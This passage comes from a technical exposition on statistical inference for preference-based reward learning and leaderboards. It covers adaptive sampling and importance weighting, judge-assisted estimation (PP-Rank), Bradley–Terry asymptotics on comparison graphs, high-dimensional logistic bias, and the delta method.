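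One solution is to change the selection rule. Halder and colleagues multiply the variance of the distributions in Thompson sampling by a slowly growing factor γ, which keeps the algorithm from abandoning an option too early. They prove that if at most two options tie for best, the tied options are chosen equally often in the long run and all the averages are asymptotically normal. They credit Yan and Zhong with the general case. But the bound on the reward lost to inferior choices grows by a factor of at most γ. In their simulation with 10,000 rounds, γ was about 9.7, and the intervals had close to nominal coverage.

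They took the idea from UCB, an algorithm that picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. Lin and colleagues list UCB among the rules that violate the stability condition, but Halder and colleagues cite recent proofs that the number of times UCB picks each option does stabilize.

### Square-root weights

A developer who has already collected the data can change the estimator instead. Let π_t(a) be the probability, given the past, that comparison t shows pair a. Zhang and colleagues multiply the loss on each comparison by

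W_t = √(π_ref(a_t)/π_t(a_t)),

where a_t is the pair actually shown and π_ref is a fixed distribution over pairs chosen in advance, for example the uniform one. They call these *square-root importance weights*.

The weight depends only on the past and on the current pair, so the weighted gradient still has mean zero. Its covariance given the past contains the square of the weight:

Σ_a π_t(a) · [π_ref(a)/π_t(a)] · σ′(Δ*_a) g_a g_aᵀ = Σ_a π_ref(a) σ′(Δ*_a) g_a g_aᵀ.

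The selection probabilities cancel, so every comparison contributes the same covariance regardless of what happened before it. Suppose the algorithm currently shows two kinds of pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With a uniform π_ref, the squared weights are 0.56 and 5. Multiplying each by its probability gives 0.5 for both kinds, as if they had been shown with equal probability. The central limit theorem then holds even when the selection rule is unstable.

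The Hessian contains the weight itself rather than its square, so the selection probabilities do not cancel there and it can stay random. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues therefore describes the product of the Hessian and the error, not the error alone:

Σ^(−1/2) Ĥ √n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, I),

where Ĥ is the weighted sample Hessian and Σ is the covariance above. This gives a valid joint confidence region for all the parameters, but it does not justify a sandwich variance for one of them. To get an interval for a single parameter, one has to project the joint region onto its axis, and this becomes expensive in high dimensions. A projected 95 per cent interval is 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary one with six parameters, and about 24 times as wide with the 2,048 reward parameters of the PRISM application.

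Zhang and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with six parameters, using Thompson sampling on two equally good options and 5,000 repetitions. Nominal 90 per cent regions from the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate contained the true parameters less than 90 per cent of the time, and more data did not help. The weighted regions had reliable coverage. Intervals without the projection also did well, though no theorem supports them. The selection probabilities must be bounded away from zero, so the experiment kept them between 0.05 and 0.95.

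The method also needs a correct preference model. Let q_a be the true probability that the first response wins in pair a. Given the past, the mean of the weighted gradient is

Σ_a √(π_t(a) π_ref(a)) (σ(Δ*_a) − q_a) g_a.

Every bracket is zero if the model is correct. Otherwise, the sum depends on π_t, and no fixed θ* makes it zero in every round. In the earlier two-group example, where 90 per cent of the pairs have g = 3, square-root weights move the estimate only from 0.78 to 0.82, while the target under an even mix is 0.90.

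### Full weights and a fixed target

Full weights, 1/π_t(a_t) without the square root, do restore the even-mix target, as shown earlier. The mean of the weighted gradient given the past is now

Σ_a (σ(Δ*_a) − q_a) g_a,

which does not involve π_t and is zero at the target that gives all pairs equal weight. The gradients are again a martingale difference sequence, even though the model is wrong. The weighted Hessian also stops depending on the selection rule.

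But the covariance now contains 1/π_t(a), so it converges only if the selection probabilities do. Square-root weights guarantee a stable covariance if the model is correct, and full weights guarantee a fixed target if the selection probabilities converge. Neither guarantee holds when the model is wrong and the probabilities also fail to converge.

Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, propose the fully weighted estimator and show that it needs selection probabilities that converge. They also find that LinUCB, a widely used version of UCB that assumes a linear model, may fail to converge when the linear model is wrong. In their examples, algorithms oscillate or end up at one of several limits. A later paper with the same title (2026) states the requirement in terms of suitably scaled inverse probabilities and verifies it for several families of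 rules, including ones that change smoothly with their estimates.

Full weights also make the estimate less precise. In the two-group example with 10,000 comparisons, the standard error rises from 0.0185 with an even mix to 0.022 when only 10 per cent of the pairs have g = 1. At 1 per cent it is 0.057, because about a hundred comparisons with weights of 50 then determine much of the estimate.

### Adding the predictions of a judge

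Sargent and colleagues reduce this cost by using a language model as a judge. Their method, PP-Rank, keeps the equal-weight target described earlier. It builds on prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of human labels with predictions for a large set of unlabelled cases.

The platform has n human comparisons and N further prompts without human labels. The judge gives a probability f_a(x) that a person would prefer the first model of pair a on prompt x. Write s_a(z; θ) = (σ(Δ_a) − z) g_a for the gradient of the loss on pair a. PP-Rank solves

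(1/N) Σ_i Σ_a λ_a s_a(f_a(x̃_i); θ) + (1/n) Σ_t [1/π_t(a_t)] [s_{a_t}(z_t; θ) − λ_{a_t} s_{a_t}(f_{a_t}(x_t); θ)] = 0.

The first term is the gradient if the judge labels every pair on the N extra prompts x̃_i. The second corrects for the difference between the judge's predictions and people's labels on the prompts that people did label. The judge's predictions appear in the two terms with opposite signs and cancel on average, so a biased judge does not bias the estimate. The number λ_a sets how much the judge's predictions count for pair a, and setting every λ_a to zero gives the fully weighted estimator without a judge.

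The gain is easiest to see for the win rate when the platform always shows the same pair of models. Suppose people prefer the first model with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, and the judge predicts these probabilities exactly. A human label has variance 0.25, but the difference between the label and the judge's prediction has variance 0.09. With unlimited extra prompts and λ = 1, 1,000 human labels estimate the win rate as precisely as about 2,800 would without the judge.

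If there are only three extra prompts for each human label, the judge's average is uncertain too. This adds 0.16/3 to the variance, for a total of 0.143. Reducing λ to 0.75 lowers the variance to its minimum of 0.13.

Theorem 1 of the paper has the same structure. With r the limit of n/N,

√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, J⁻¹(r Cov(W) + V)J⁻ᵀ).

J is the Hessian, summed over the pairs. W is the judge's weighted gradient, so r Cov(W) is the uncertainty from the extra prompts, which vanishes if they far outnumber the human labels. V is the uncertainty from the human correction. It contains the squared difference between the human gradient and the judge's weighted gradient, divided by the pair's long-run selection probability. A good judge makes this difference small for pairs whose low selection probability would otherwise inflate V.

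The theorem assumes that the selection probabilities converge and never fall below a fixed minimum, that the platform picks each pair without knowing how the person will vote, and that no model wins every comparison against another. It also assumes that prompts and potential votes are independent from round to round, which rules out the repeat voters discussed earlier. It does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct. The proof treats the human and judge terms jointly because the platform may also use the extra prompts when it picks pairs.

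Sargent and colleagues derive a formula for the weights λ_a that minimise the total variance of the parameters, and they estimate these weights from the same data. Estimating them adds an error too small to change the limit. With these weights, the total variance in large samples is no higher than without the judge. This guarantee covers only the sum of the variances, so the estimated difference between two particular models could still become less precise.

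### The evidence for PP-Rank

The main experiment ranks ten language models using 10,000 simulated human comparisons and 30,000 extra prompts, and is repeated 1,000 times. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, takes the place of human judges. The response with the higher score wins, and close scores count as a tie. The sampling rule picks a pair of models at random with probability 0.1, and otherwise picks a pair from the five current leaders.

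The next table gives the coverage of nominal 90 per cent intervals under this rule, called "greedy", and three others. Each entry is the lowest coverage among the 45 pairwise differences between model scores. PPI++ is an earlier prediction-powered method that assumes independent data.

| Sampling rule | Human labels, unweighted | Human labels, fully weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
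| Greedy | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Closest scores first | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena 2024 | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Arena 2025 (variant) | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

The coverage estimates of 87 and 88 per cent are no cause for concern. Even if all 45 intervals had exactly 90 per cent coverage, the lowest of the 45 estimates, each based on 1,000 trials, would be about 88 per cent. The unweighted fit fails mainly because the sampling rule shifts the value it estimates. It does well under the 2024 rule because that rule spreads votes almost evenly.

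Under the greedy rule, PP-Rank's intervals for the scores are 19 per cent narrower than those of the weighted fit without a judge, which is equivalent to collecting about 50 per cent more labels. The mean squared error is 36 per cent lower. With the same rule for choosing pairs, PP-Rank also raises the success rate in finding the single best model from 52 to 74 per cent.

It is uncertain how much of this gain would carry over to real voters. The simulated voter always gives the same answer to the same prompt and responses, whereas people are inconsistent, and no judge can predict that inconsistency. Sargent and colleagues also tuned the scale of the judge's predictions on simulated preferences from a held-out fifth of the prompts. The main experiment used one λ for all pairs, so it did not test the pair-specific weights in the theory.

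### How far exploration can fall

Random pairs are a nuisance for a platform. They show users weak models and pay for expensive ones. With a judge that predicted every individual vote correctly, PP-Rank would need no human comparisons at all, because the correction term would be zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that noisy votes make this impossible. If the outcome of a pair is random with a probability that does not depend on the prompt, and the platform's probability of showing that pair goes to zero, then no regular estimator of its win rate has an error of order 1/√n. (A regular estimator is one whose limiting distribution does not change under tiny changes in the truth.)

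If the platform shows a pair less and less often, the estimate of its win rate can still converge, but more slowly, because there are fewer votes. Suppose the platform shows a pair with probability 1/√t in round t. After a million rounds it has about 2,000 votes on that pair, and the standard error of the win rate is 0.011. With a million votes, the standard error would have been 0.0005.

The theorem concerns the win rate of one pair and makes no assumption linking it to other pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the platform could infer how A compares with C from votes on A against B and on B against C, and could stop showing A against C. Without relying on the model, it has to keep exploring by showing that pair.

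A judge can still lower the required amount of exploration. PP-Rank includes a procedure that starts from the exploration rate a platform would use without a judge and calculates an upper bound on the variance at that rate. It then finds the lower rate that gives the same bound with a judge, and updates this rate as votes come in. Sargent and colleagues tested the procedure on four simulated models priced between 7 cents and 40 dollars per million tokens, using judges of varying quality.

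| Correlation of the judge with the true win probability | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Precision stayed the same or improved slightly in every case. Most of the savings require a very good judge, and even a judge given the exact win probabilities saves only about half of the cost.

### Letting the prompts do the exploring

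*Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a normal limit even though its method stops deliberate exploration altogether. It assumes that the score of language model i on a prompt with features x is xᵀθ_i and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The sampling rule has two stages. Up to round T₀, it picks a random pair of models with probability t^(−α) in round t. Otherwise, it compares the model with the highest estimated score on the current prompt against a random opponent. After T₀, it always chooses the pair in the second way.

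Two assumptions replace exploration and together make the accumulated information stabilize. The first is that each model is the best one for a substantial and varied share of prompts, so every model keeps being selected as new prompts arrive. The second is that near-ties for first place are uncommon, with the probability that the best model leads by less than δ at most proportional to δ. This excludes the situation in which Thompson sampling fails, where two options tie in every round.

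The estimator needs no selection probabilities. It starts from a penalised maximum likelihood fit, then removes the bias caused by the penalty with one Newton step on the unpenalised loss, under the constraint that the parameters of all models sum to zero. Lu and colleagues prove that each model's parameter vector is then asymptotically normal as the numbers of rounds and models grow, with a variance taken from the inverse Hessian. Because the method uses neither a sandwich variance estimator nor reweighting, the result depends entirely on the linear Bradley–Terry model being correct.

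In simulations with 500 rounds and 500 repetitions, the coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals approached 95 per cent as rounds accumulated. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it requires T₀ to exceed a large constant times about 1.6 billion in the setting with five models, and the simulation used T₀ = 200. A rule that never explored estimated the parameters badly and picked poor models. One that continued to explore estimated the parameters best but picked worse models.

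They also ranked five language models on 100 anatomy questions, with GPT-4 rather than humans choosing the winners. GPT-4o mini ranked first. The experiment measures how quickly the estimates approach a fit to all available comparisons, so it does not test coverage.

### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, Guo and Xu, and Sargent and colleagues all use methods that require the selection probability of each comparison. None of them reports whether any published reward-learning pipeline records this probability. Their examples are simulations, bandit algorithms and leaderboards.

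Sometimes a developer can reconstruct the probabilities afterwards. Arena's 2024 rule is a formula, so anyone with the complete sequence of votes and the exact settings could recalculate them. In iterative fine-tuning, the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which the developer can recompute from saved model weights and sampling settings. But weighting comparisons by this probability can let a few of them dominate the fit, because small differences per token compound. If two policies differ by 0.05 in log-probability on each token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 200-token response differ by a factor of 22,000.

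Active learning often rules out weighting by selection probability, because a rule that always takes the most uncertain pairs from a pool selects each pair with probability one or zero.

Without the probabilities, a developer can still use ordinary maximum likelihood if the model is correct and the sampling rule is stable. Lin and colleagues mention two alternatives that do not require knowing the rule. Debiasing procedures add a correction to the estimate as data arrive, and confidence regions based on concentration inequalities hold at every sample size. In the linear-model simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one debiasing method was very sensitive to its tuning, and the concentration-based regions were reliable but very wide.

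Batches offer a simpler way out. Iterative fine-tuning usually proceeds in a few large rounds, and the developer fixes the rule for choosing the pairs in a round before seeing any of its labels. Given the earlier rounds, the comparisons in a round can then be independent, and the classical theorem applies to each round separately. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2020, for least squares in bandits, that the standardised errors from separate batches are jointly normal. If the preference model is correct, one can average them. With estimates θ̂_k and standard errors s_k from K rounds, the combined estimate is

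Σ_k (θ̂_k/s_k) / Σ_k (1/s_k), with standard error √K / Σ_k (1/s_k).

The average weights each round in proportion to the square root of its information, as with square-root importance weights. If two rounds have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.033, the average has a standard error of 0.035, compared with 0.032 for a pooled fit that ignores the dependence between rounds. If the model is wrong, each round estimates a different value, and the average has no clear meaning.

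The safest option is for a developer to set aside in advance, say, a tenth of the comparisons for pairs drawn at random from a fixed design, and to mark them. If different people supply the labels, the marked comparisons are independent data with a fixed target, whether or not the model is correct and however the other nine tenths are chosen. An interval from the marked comparisons alone is about three times as wide as one from a dataset collected entirely at random, but it requires no weights or stability assumption.

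## When the number of parameters grows with the data

The classical theorem requires the number of parameters d to stay fixed as the number of comparisons n grows (premise 6), even when the comparisons are independent and come from a fixed design. But a leaderboard adds models as votes come in, and a reward model may have thousands of features from the start. The practical question is how large n must be relative to d for the normal approximation to be accurate.

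General theorems on asymptotic normality require many observations, n, for each of the d parameters. Yan (2025) lists the main ones in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*. Portnoy proved in 1988 that maximum likelihood estimates in exponential families are asymptotically normal if d²/n goes to zero, and He and Shao proved a similar result for M-estimators in 2000 under the slightly stronger condition that (d² log d)/n goes to zero. A linear reward with 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons has d²/n of about 336. A leaderboard that compares every pair of its K models once has about K²/2 comparisons, so d²/n stays close to 2 as K grows and neither condition holds. The scores are still asymptotically normal, because each comparison involves only two of them.

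### A separate score for every item

Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved this for designs in which every pair is compared the same fixed number of times. They contrast it with a failure of maximum likelihood that Neyman and Scott described in 1948. If we measure each of many people twice, and each person has their own mean, the maximum likelihood estimate of the common measurement variance converges to half the true value, because each person's mean is estimated from only two measurements. In the Bradley–Terry design, every new item adds comparisons for all the old ones, so every score becomes more precise.

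The key step is an approximate inverse of the Hessian. Let v_i be the total information in item i's comparisons, the sum of σ′(Δ*) over them. The Hessian of the total loss has v_i on its diagonal, and its off-diagonal entries are minus the information in each pair's own comparisons. When every item has many opponents, the off-diagonal entries are individually tiny. The inverse is then close to a diagonal matrix with entries 1/v_i, plus a constant that cancels from differences. The estimated difference between items i and j therefore has variance of about

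1/v_i + 1/v_j.

With 101 equally good items and one comparison per pair, v_i = 25 and the approximation gives 0.0800. The exact inverse gives 0.0792.

The same approximation explains the normal limit. The error in item i's score is roughly the difference between its actual and expected number of wins, divided by v_i. The number of wins is a sum of independent coin flips, and errors in the opponents' scores largely average out.

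### Fewer opponents

Most leaderboards can't compare every pair. *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each pair is compared with probability p, which may shrink as the number of items K grows. Below about p = (log K)/K, some items have no opponents, so the comparison graph is disconnected. The paper proves that the estimated scores converge uniformly to the true scores if p is at least (log K)³/K and the true scores stay within a bounded range.

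Earlier proofs of this kind relied on a common opponent of the items with the largest and smallest errors, which may not exist in a sparse graph. Han and colleagues instead build a set from each of these two items by adding opponents with similar errors, then opponents of those, until each set contains more than half of all items. The two sets must then overlap, so the largest and smallest errors can't be far apart.

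Their condition for a normal limit is much stricter, because the approximate inverse becomes less accurate as the graph gets sparser. They need p to be much larger than (log K)^(1/5)/K^(1/10), which is 0.74 for 1,000 items. Their simulations suggest that this condition is stricter than necessary. With 1,000 equally good items and p = 0.083, nominal 95 per cent intervals for differences covered the truth 94 to 95 per cent of the time.

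With 100 items and about ten comparisons each, the reported coverage falls to 28 per cent. This figure seems to count the 70 per cent of runs without a finite estimate as misses. Coverage among the remaining runs would then be about 93 per cent, so separation was a bigger problem than the normal approximation.

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, closed most of the gap by not inverting the Hessian. They write each score's error as the surplus of wins divided by v_i, plus a remainder, and derive an equation for the remainders alone. To bound the remainders, they compare the full fit with fits that leave out two items at a time. A fit without two items doesn't depend on those items' results, so they can separate errors that otherwise depend on each other. The variance is again 1/v_i, but each item needs only somewhat more than (log K)^(3/2)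 opponents. For 1,000 items that is about 18, ignoring constants, while the graph needs about 7 opponents per item to be connected.

This result still assumes that all pairs are equally likely to be compared, to within a constant factor, but real platforms pair some models far more often than others.

### Comparisons as an electrical network

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) allows an arbitrary fixed set of comparisons. It treats the comparisons as an electrical network in which the conductance between two items is the information in their comparisons. The limiting variance of a score difference is the effective resistance between the two items, which is the voltage that drives one unit of current between them.

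In the earlier example with three equally good responses, the two links have resistances of 0.01 and 0.16, which add up in series to 0.17, the variance found before. If annotators also compared responses 1 and 3 directly 25 times, the new link would run in parallel with these two, and the variance would fall to 0.08.

The normal limit holds for a chosen pair if

λ₂²R is much larger than (log K)⁴,

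where R is the effective resistance between the two items and λ₂ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian of the total loss. A small λ₂ means that some group of items has only weak links to the rest. The proof takes a single Newton-like step from the true scores, applies a central limit theorem to that step, and bounds what remains. In an evenly connected graph, the condition requires each item's information to be much larger than (log K)⁴, or 2,277 for 1,000 items. That is far more than Gao and colleagues need, so the general theorem has a price.

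Unlike the conditions in earlier theorems, this one can hold for one pair of items and fail for another in the same dataset. Han and colleagues study a design in which two popular items are compared with all the others, but the others are never compared with each other. Suppose there are 10,000 others, each with a true score of 0 and each compared 25 times with each popular item. The popular items have scores of log 2 and −log 2, so their true difference is 1.39. The resistance between them gives a standard error of 0.006. But each of the other scores is estimated from only 50 comparisons, and the errors in these scores push the estimated difference up by about 0.03, or five standard errors. A confidence interval based on that standard error would almost never contain the true difference, despite half a million comparisons. The estimated difference between two unpopular items has a standard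 error of 0.42, so a bias of 0.03 would hardly matter.

### Why covariate coefficients are biased

Bias also appears when all comparisons share a parameter. Yan adds *covariates* to the model, variables that describe the circumstances of a comparison, so item i beats item j with probability σ(u_i − u_j + γᵀx). If x = 1 when item i appears first and −1 when it appears second, γ measures the advantage of appearing first. Yan shows that, with a fixed number of covariates and a bounded number of comparisons per pair, the estimated scores have a normal limit centred on the true scores. The estimate of γ also has a normal limit, but it is not centred on the true γ.

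The reason is that the scores and γ converge at different rates. With one comparison per pair, each score is estimated from about K comparisons and has an error of order 1/√K. The coefficient γ is estimated from all K²/2 comparisons and has an error of order 1/K. Estimating K scores creates a bias of order 1/K in both the scores and γ. This bias is negligible compared with the error in the scores, but it is as large as the standard error of γ.

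Suppose the items are equally good, each appears first half the time, and γ = 1, so the item shown first wins 73 per cent of the time. With K items, the classical formula for logistic regression gives a leading bias of 2.35/K, and the standard error is 3.19/K. For 100 items, these are 0.024 and 0.032, and a nominal 95 per cent interval covers γ about 89 per cent of the time. Adding items doesn't improve coverage, because the bias and standard error shrink at the same rate, but adding comparisons per pair does. With 99 comparisons per pair, the bias is 7 per cent of a standard error. Yan provides a corrected estimate that subtracts the bias.

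Leaving out the covariate does not solve the problem. In Yan's simulations, where the lower-numbered item always had the advantage, the error of the model fitted without covariates did not shrink as the number of items grew.

### Thousands of features

A linear reward uses the same parameters for all comparisons, so items don't have their own scores. Liu and colleagues report a feature dimension of 4,096 for both Mistral 7B and LLaMA 7B. With 50,000 comparisons, the ratio κ = d/n is about 0.08, or about 12 comparisons per parameter. At this ratio, the classical formulas already fail for some quantities.

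Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès worked out what happens in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019). They let d and n grow together with κ fixed, and assume that the features are normally distributed and the logistic model is correct. The estimate then does not converge to θ*. For a new comparison with true reward gap Δ*, the fitted gap behaves like

M = αΔ* + sZ,

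where Z is standard normal noise, α is an inflation factor greater than 1, and s does not go to zero. The fit uses the noise in thousands of directions to explain the labels, which makes annotators look more consistent than they are and stretches the rewards.

Three equations determine α and s. Adding a comparison with label z to the data moves its fitted gap from M to a value F that satisfies

F = M + c(z − σ(F)),

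where c measures how easily one comparison can move its own gap. The equations are

E[Δ*(z − σ(F))] = 0,

c² E[(z − σ(F))²] = κs²,

E[cσ′(F)/(1 + cσ′(F))] = κ.

The first equation sets the gradient in the direction of θ* to zero at the estimate. In the second, the noise in fitted gaps comes from the residuals of the other comparisons. The fraction in the third is a comparison's leverage, which is the share of its fitted gap that its own label determines. The leverages always sum to the number of parameters. As κ goes to zero, α goes to 1 and s² approaches κ/E[σ′(Δ*)], the classical result.

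The table gives approximate solutions for 4,096 features when true reward gaps have variance 5. At that variance, someone who knew the true reward could predict 80 per cent of the labels. The second-to-last column shows how far the real standard deviation of a weight exceeds the value from the true Fisher information, and the last column shows how far it exceeds the standard error that software computes from the Hessian at θ̂.

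| Comparisons | κ | Weights inflated by | Excess over Fisher information | Excess over software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.02 | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 13% | 20% | 6% |
| 20,480 | 0.20 | 50% | 78% | 22% |
| below about 12,600 | above 0.33 | no finite estimate | – | – |

Sur and Candès simulated the third case with 800 features and 4,000 observations, and the fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times the true ones. Software understates the standard errors less than the Fisher information does, because inflated gaps flatten the Hessian and so widen the reported errors. The ordinary sandwich estimator does not correct the remaining understatement because its residuals come from the same fit and are too small, with a mean square of 0.125 at κ = 0.08 compared with 0.141 at θ*.

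The effect of this bias depends on the quantity being estimated. With 50,000 comparisons, a nominal 95 per cent interval for a weight of typical size still covers the true value about 92 per cent of the time, because the bias in one weight is small relative to its standard error. But the biases all inflate the weights, so they add up in the overall scale of the reward. The scale is inflated by 13 per cent, which is 14 times its classical standard error of 0.9 per cent. The condition on d²/n arises because the bias in the scale is proportional to d/n and its standard error to 1/√n, so their ratio is negligible only if d/√n is small.

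The predictions are also overconfident. A fitted gap of 2 implies an 88 per cent chance of winning, but at κ = 0.08 the higher-scored response in such a pair would win only about 80 per cent of the time.

### When the estimate stops existing

With too few comparisons, the data are separated, as described earlier, and no finite estimate exists. Candès and Sur showed in a companion paper that, for normal features, separation sets in abruptly at a critical κ. If annotators choose at random, this threshold is κ = 1/2, a result Thomas Cover found in 1965, so 4,096 features need 8,192 comparisons. Predictable labels are easier to separate, so for gaps with variance 5 the requirement rises to about 12,600. When κ is still well below the threshold, the estimates are finite but hugely inflated.

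Li and Xu, by contrast, assume nothing about how the features are distributed. For any fixed set of comparisons, they derive a sample size above which a finite estimate exists with high probability, and they split the estimate's error into a linear random term, a second-order bias and a remainder. The sample size needed for near-optimal accuracy depends on an effective rank of the inverse information matrix, and this rank can be smaller than the number of parameters. Because the guarantees hold only up to constant and logarithmic factors, they can't replace the percentages in the table.

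### Do transformer features fit the theory?

Sur and Candès's theory allows correlated features. Any invertible linear transformation of the features leaves the fitted gaps unchanged, so an unpenalised fit with strongly correlated normal features is just as inflated as one with independent features. Many mathematicians have since extended results of this kind to non-normal features whose typical weighted sums are close to normal.

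Hidden states come from a trained network, and nothing in the training makes their differences normally distributed. A more serious concern is that the length of g varies greatly between pairs. It is close to zero for two near-identical answers but may be large for a refusal and a long essay. Noureddine El Karoui has shown for related high-dimensional regressions that such variation changes the limits even if the directions are perfectly random. As an extreme case, suppose half of the 50,000 pairs are duplicates with g = 0. Their labels carry no information, so the effective κ is 0.16. If the gaps in the remaining pairs still have variance 5, the inflation is about 35 per cent instead of 13. Li and Xu also cite a result that, for discrete features, whether a finite estimate exists can depend strongly on the direction of θ*.

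Instead of trusting the normal assumption, a developer can use the actual feature differences and a plausible θ to simulate labels from the Bradley–Terry model, then refit the reward and see how far the fitted gaps are inflated. The θ should be a shrunken version of θ̂ with a realistic prediction accuracy, because the gaps under θ̂ itself are already too large. This checks the effect of the features, but not the effects of a wrong preference model or repeated annotators.

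### Ridge penalties and debiasing

A ridge penalty gives a finite estimate at any κ, reduces the noise, and lowers the effective number of parameters. If the Hessian has eigenvalues a_j and the penalty is (λ/2)‖θ‖², that number is the sum of a_j/(a_j + λ). For example, if 100 directions have curvature 0.1, the other 3,996 have curvature 0.0001, and λ = 0.001, the effective number is about 460 instead of 4,096. Correlated features help the penalised fit, unlike the unpenalised one.

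Fariborz Salehi, Ehsan Abbasi and Babak Hassibi extended the fixed-ratio theory to penalised logistic regression in 2019. When the features are independent and normal, the estimate is again a multiple of θ* plus noise, but the multiple now depends on λ and can be less than 1. Developers usually choose the λ that best predicts held-out labels. That λ tends to shrink the weights below their true values, because shrinking noisy gaps improves prediction. Ridge intervals built with it are therefore not centred on θ*.

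There are several ways to remove the bias:

- **Rescaling.** Sur and Candès divide the estimate by α and use s for the standard errors. This requires the variance of the true gaps, which nobody observes. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues showed in 2021 how to estimate what is needed from a single fit, using approximate leave-one-out predictions. The result relies on the assumptions about the features.
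- **Firth's correction** removes the leading term of the bias, which accounts for about 11 of the 13 percentage points at κ = 0.08. Higher-order terms remain, and they grow quickly with κ.
- **A debiased lasso** starts from a penalised fit that sets most weights to zero, then corrects it with a Newton-like step. The standard theory requires the number of nonzero weights to be much smaller than √n/log d, or 27 in the example. It seems unlikely that only a handful of a transformer's 4,096 hidden dimensions matter to annotators.

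A simpler correction may be more useful for the later training stage. A developer can multiply all fitted gaps by the single number that minimises the logistic loss on held-out comparisons. That number is about 0.71 in the example, whereas removing the bias in the weights would take a factor of 1/1.13, or 0.88. The smaller factor also allows for noise. It makes predicted probabilities roughly correct on average, but it is the wrong factor for estimating θ*.

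### Leaderboards and reward models

*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* lists the sizes of several preference datasets, two of which show how different the two problems are. The last three rows assume one score per model for Chatbot Arena and a linear reward with 4,096 features for HH-RLHF.

| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 136,000 | 160,000 |
| Items compared | 53 models | 320,000 responses |
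| Comparisons per item | about 5,100 | 1 |
| Free parameters d | 52 | 4,096 |
| d/n | 0.0004 | 0.026 |
| d²/n | 0.02 | 105 |

Chatbot Arena has almost 100 votes per pair on average, so the classical theorem with fixed d is a good approximation for most of its models if the theorem's other premises hold. The growing-item theory matters more for much larger leaderboards. The classical approximation is worse for a newly added model, even on a small leaderboard, because the precision of the model's score depends mainly on its own votes, and it has few of them.

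In HH-RLHF, the comparisons form isolated pairs, so no theorem about item scores applies. For gaps with variance 5, the fixed-ratio theory predicts an inflation of about 3.5 per cent at this κ, which is seven times the classical standard error of the reward's scale. These figures assume a linear head on fixed features. If all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter network are trained, d/n is about 44,000, far above the range in which an unpenalised estimate exists.

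## The delta method: from parameters to rewards and policies

The delta method uses θ̂ and an estimate of its limiting covariance matrix, Ω = A⁻¹BA⁻¹, to compute an error bar for a quantity such as the reward gap between two responses or the value of a policy, provided the quantity is a smooth function of θ. We again assume that the number of parameters is fixed and that θ̂ is asymptotically normal.

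### The first-order rule

Let f(θ) be the quantity of interest and h its gradient at θ*. Differentiability means that

f(θ̂) = f(θ*) + hᵀ(θ̂ − θ*) + a remainder of smaller order than ‖θ̂ − θ*‖.

Multiplying by √n makes the remainder vanish, because √n(θ̂ − θ*) stays bounded in probability. The middle term is a linear combination of approximately normal variables, so

√n(f(θ̂) − f(θ*)) → N(0, hᵀΩh).

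The standard error of f(θ̂) is √(hᵀΩh/n), with h and Ω evaluated at θ̂. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, remark that the origins of the delta method are obscure. They cite a 2012 article that credits the economist Robert Dorfman, whose 1938 paper was published by the Worcester State Hospital.

For a linear reward, the reward gap between two responses is θᵀg, so h = g and there is no remainder. In the earlier example with 400 comparisons, suppose θ̂ = 1 with a standard error of 0.091. A new pair with g = 2 then has a fitted gap of 2 and a standard error of 2 × 0.091 = 0.182.

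The probability that the first response wins is σ(θg), whose derivative with respect to θ is gσ′(θg). At g = 2 the estimate is 0.881 and the standard error is 2 × 0.105 × 0.091, or about 0.019, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 84.3 to 91.8 per cent. Another method is to compute the interval for the gap θg, 1.64 to 2.36, and apply σ to its endpoints, which gives 83.8 to 91.3 per cent. The two intervals agree to first order, but the second is preferable because it covers the true probability exactly when the interval for the gap covers the true gap, since σ is increasing.

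The choice of interval matters more in small samples. With 25 comparisons instead of 400, the standard error of θ̂ would be 0.364. At g = 3, the symmetric interval for the win probability would run from 86 to 105 per cent, while the interval computed on the logit scale would run from 70 to 99 per cent.

### The value of a fixed policy

Preference data do not identify the level of a policy's average reward, so a developer has to compare it with the average for another policy on the same prompts, usually the reference policy. For a linear reward, the difference in average reward is θᵀh, where h is the difference between the two policies' average features. When the policy is fixed, the Kullback–Leibler penalty does not depend on θ, so it shifts the value without adding uncertainty.

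Suppose a policy's responses average 1.5 more units of the single feature than the reference responses. Its estimated gain is 1.5, with a standard error of 1.5 × 0.091 = 0.137. In practice the developer also has to estimate h by generating responses to a sample of test prompts. If the fitted gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, then using 10,000 test prompts adds an independent error of 0.02, and the total standard error is 0.138. Generating more responses would reduce only the 0.02 error. An error bar based only on the scatter of scores across prompts would be ±0.04 instead of ±0.27.

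This is a simple case of *two-step estimation*, in which an estimate from one dataset enters the calculation on another. Newey and McFadden treat the general case. Let ψ̂ solve a second equation of the form (1/m) Σ s(vᵢ; ψ, θ̂) = 0. Expanding around the true values gives

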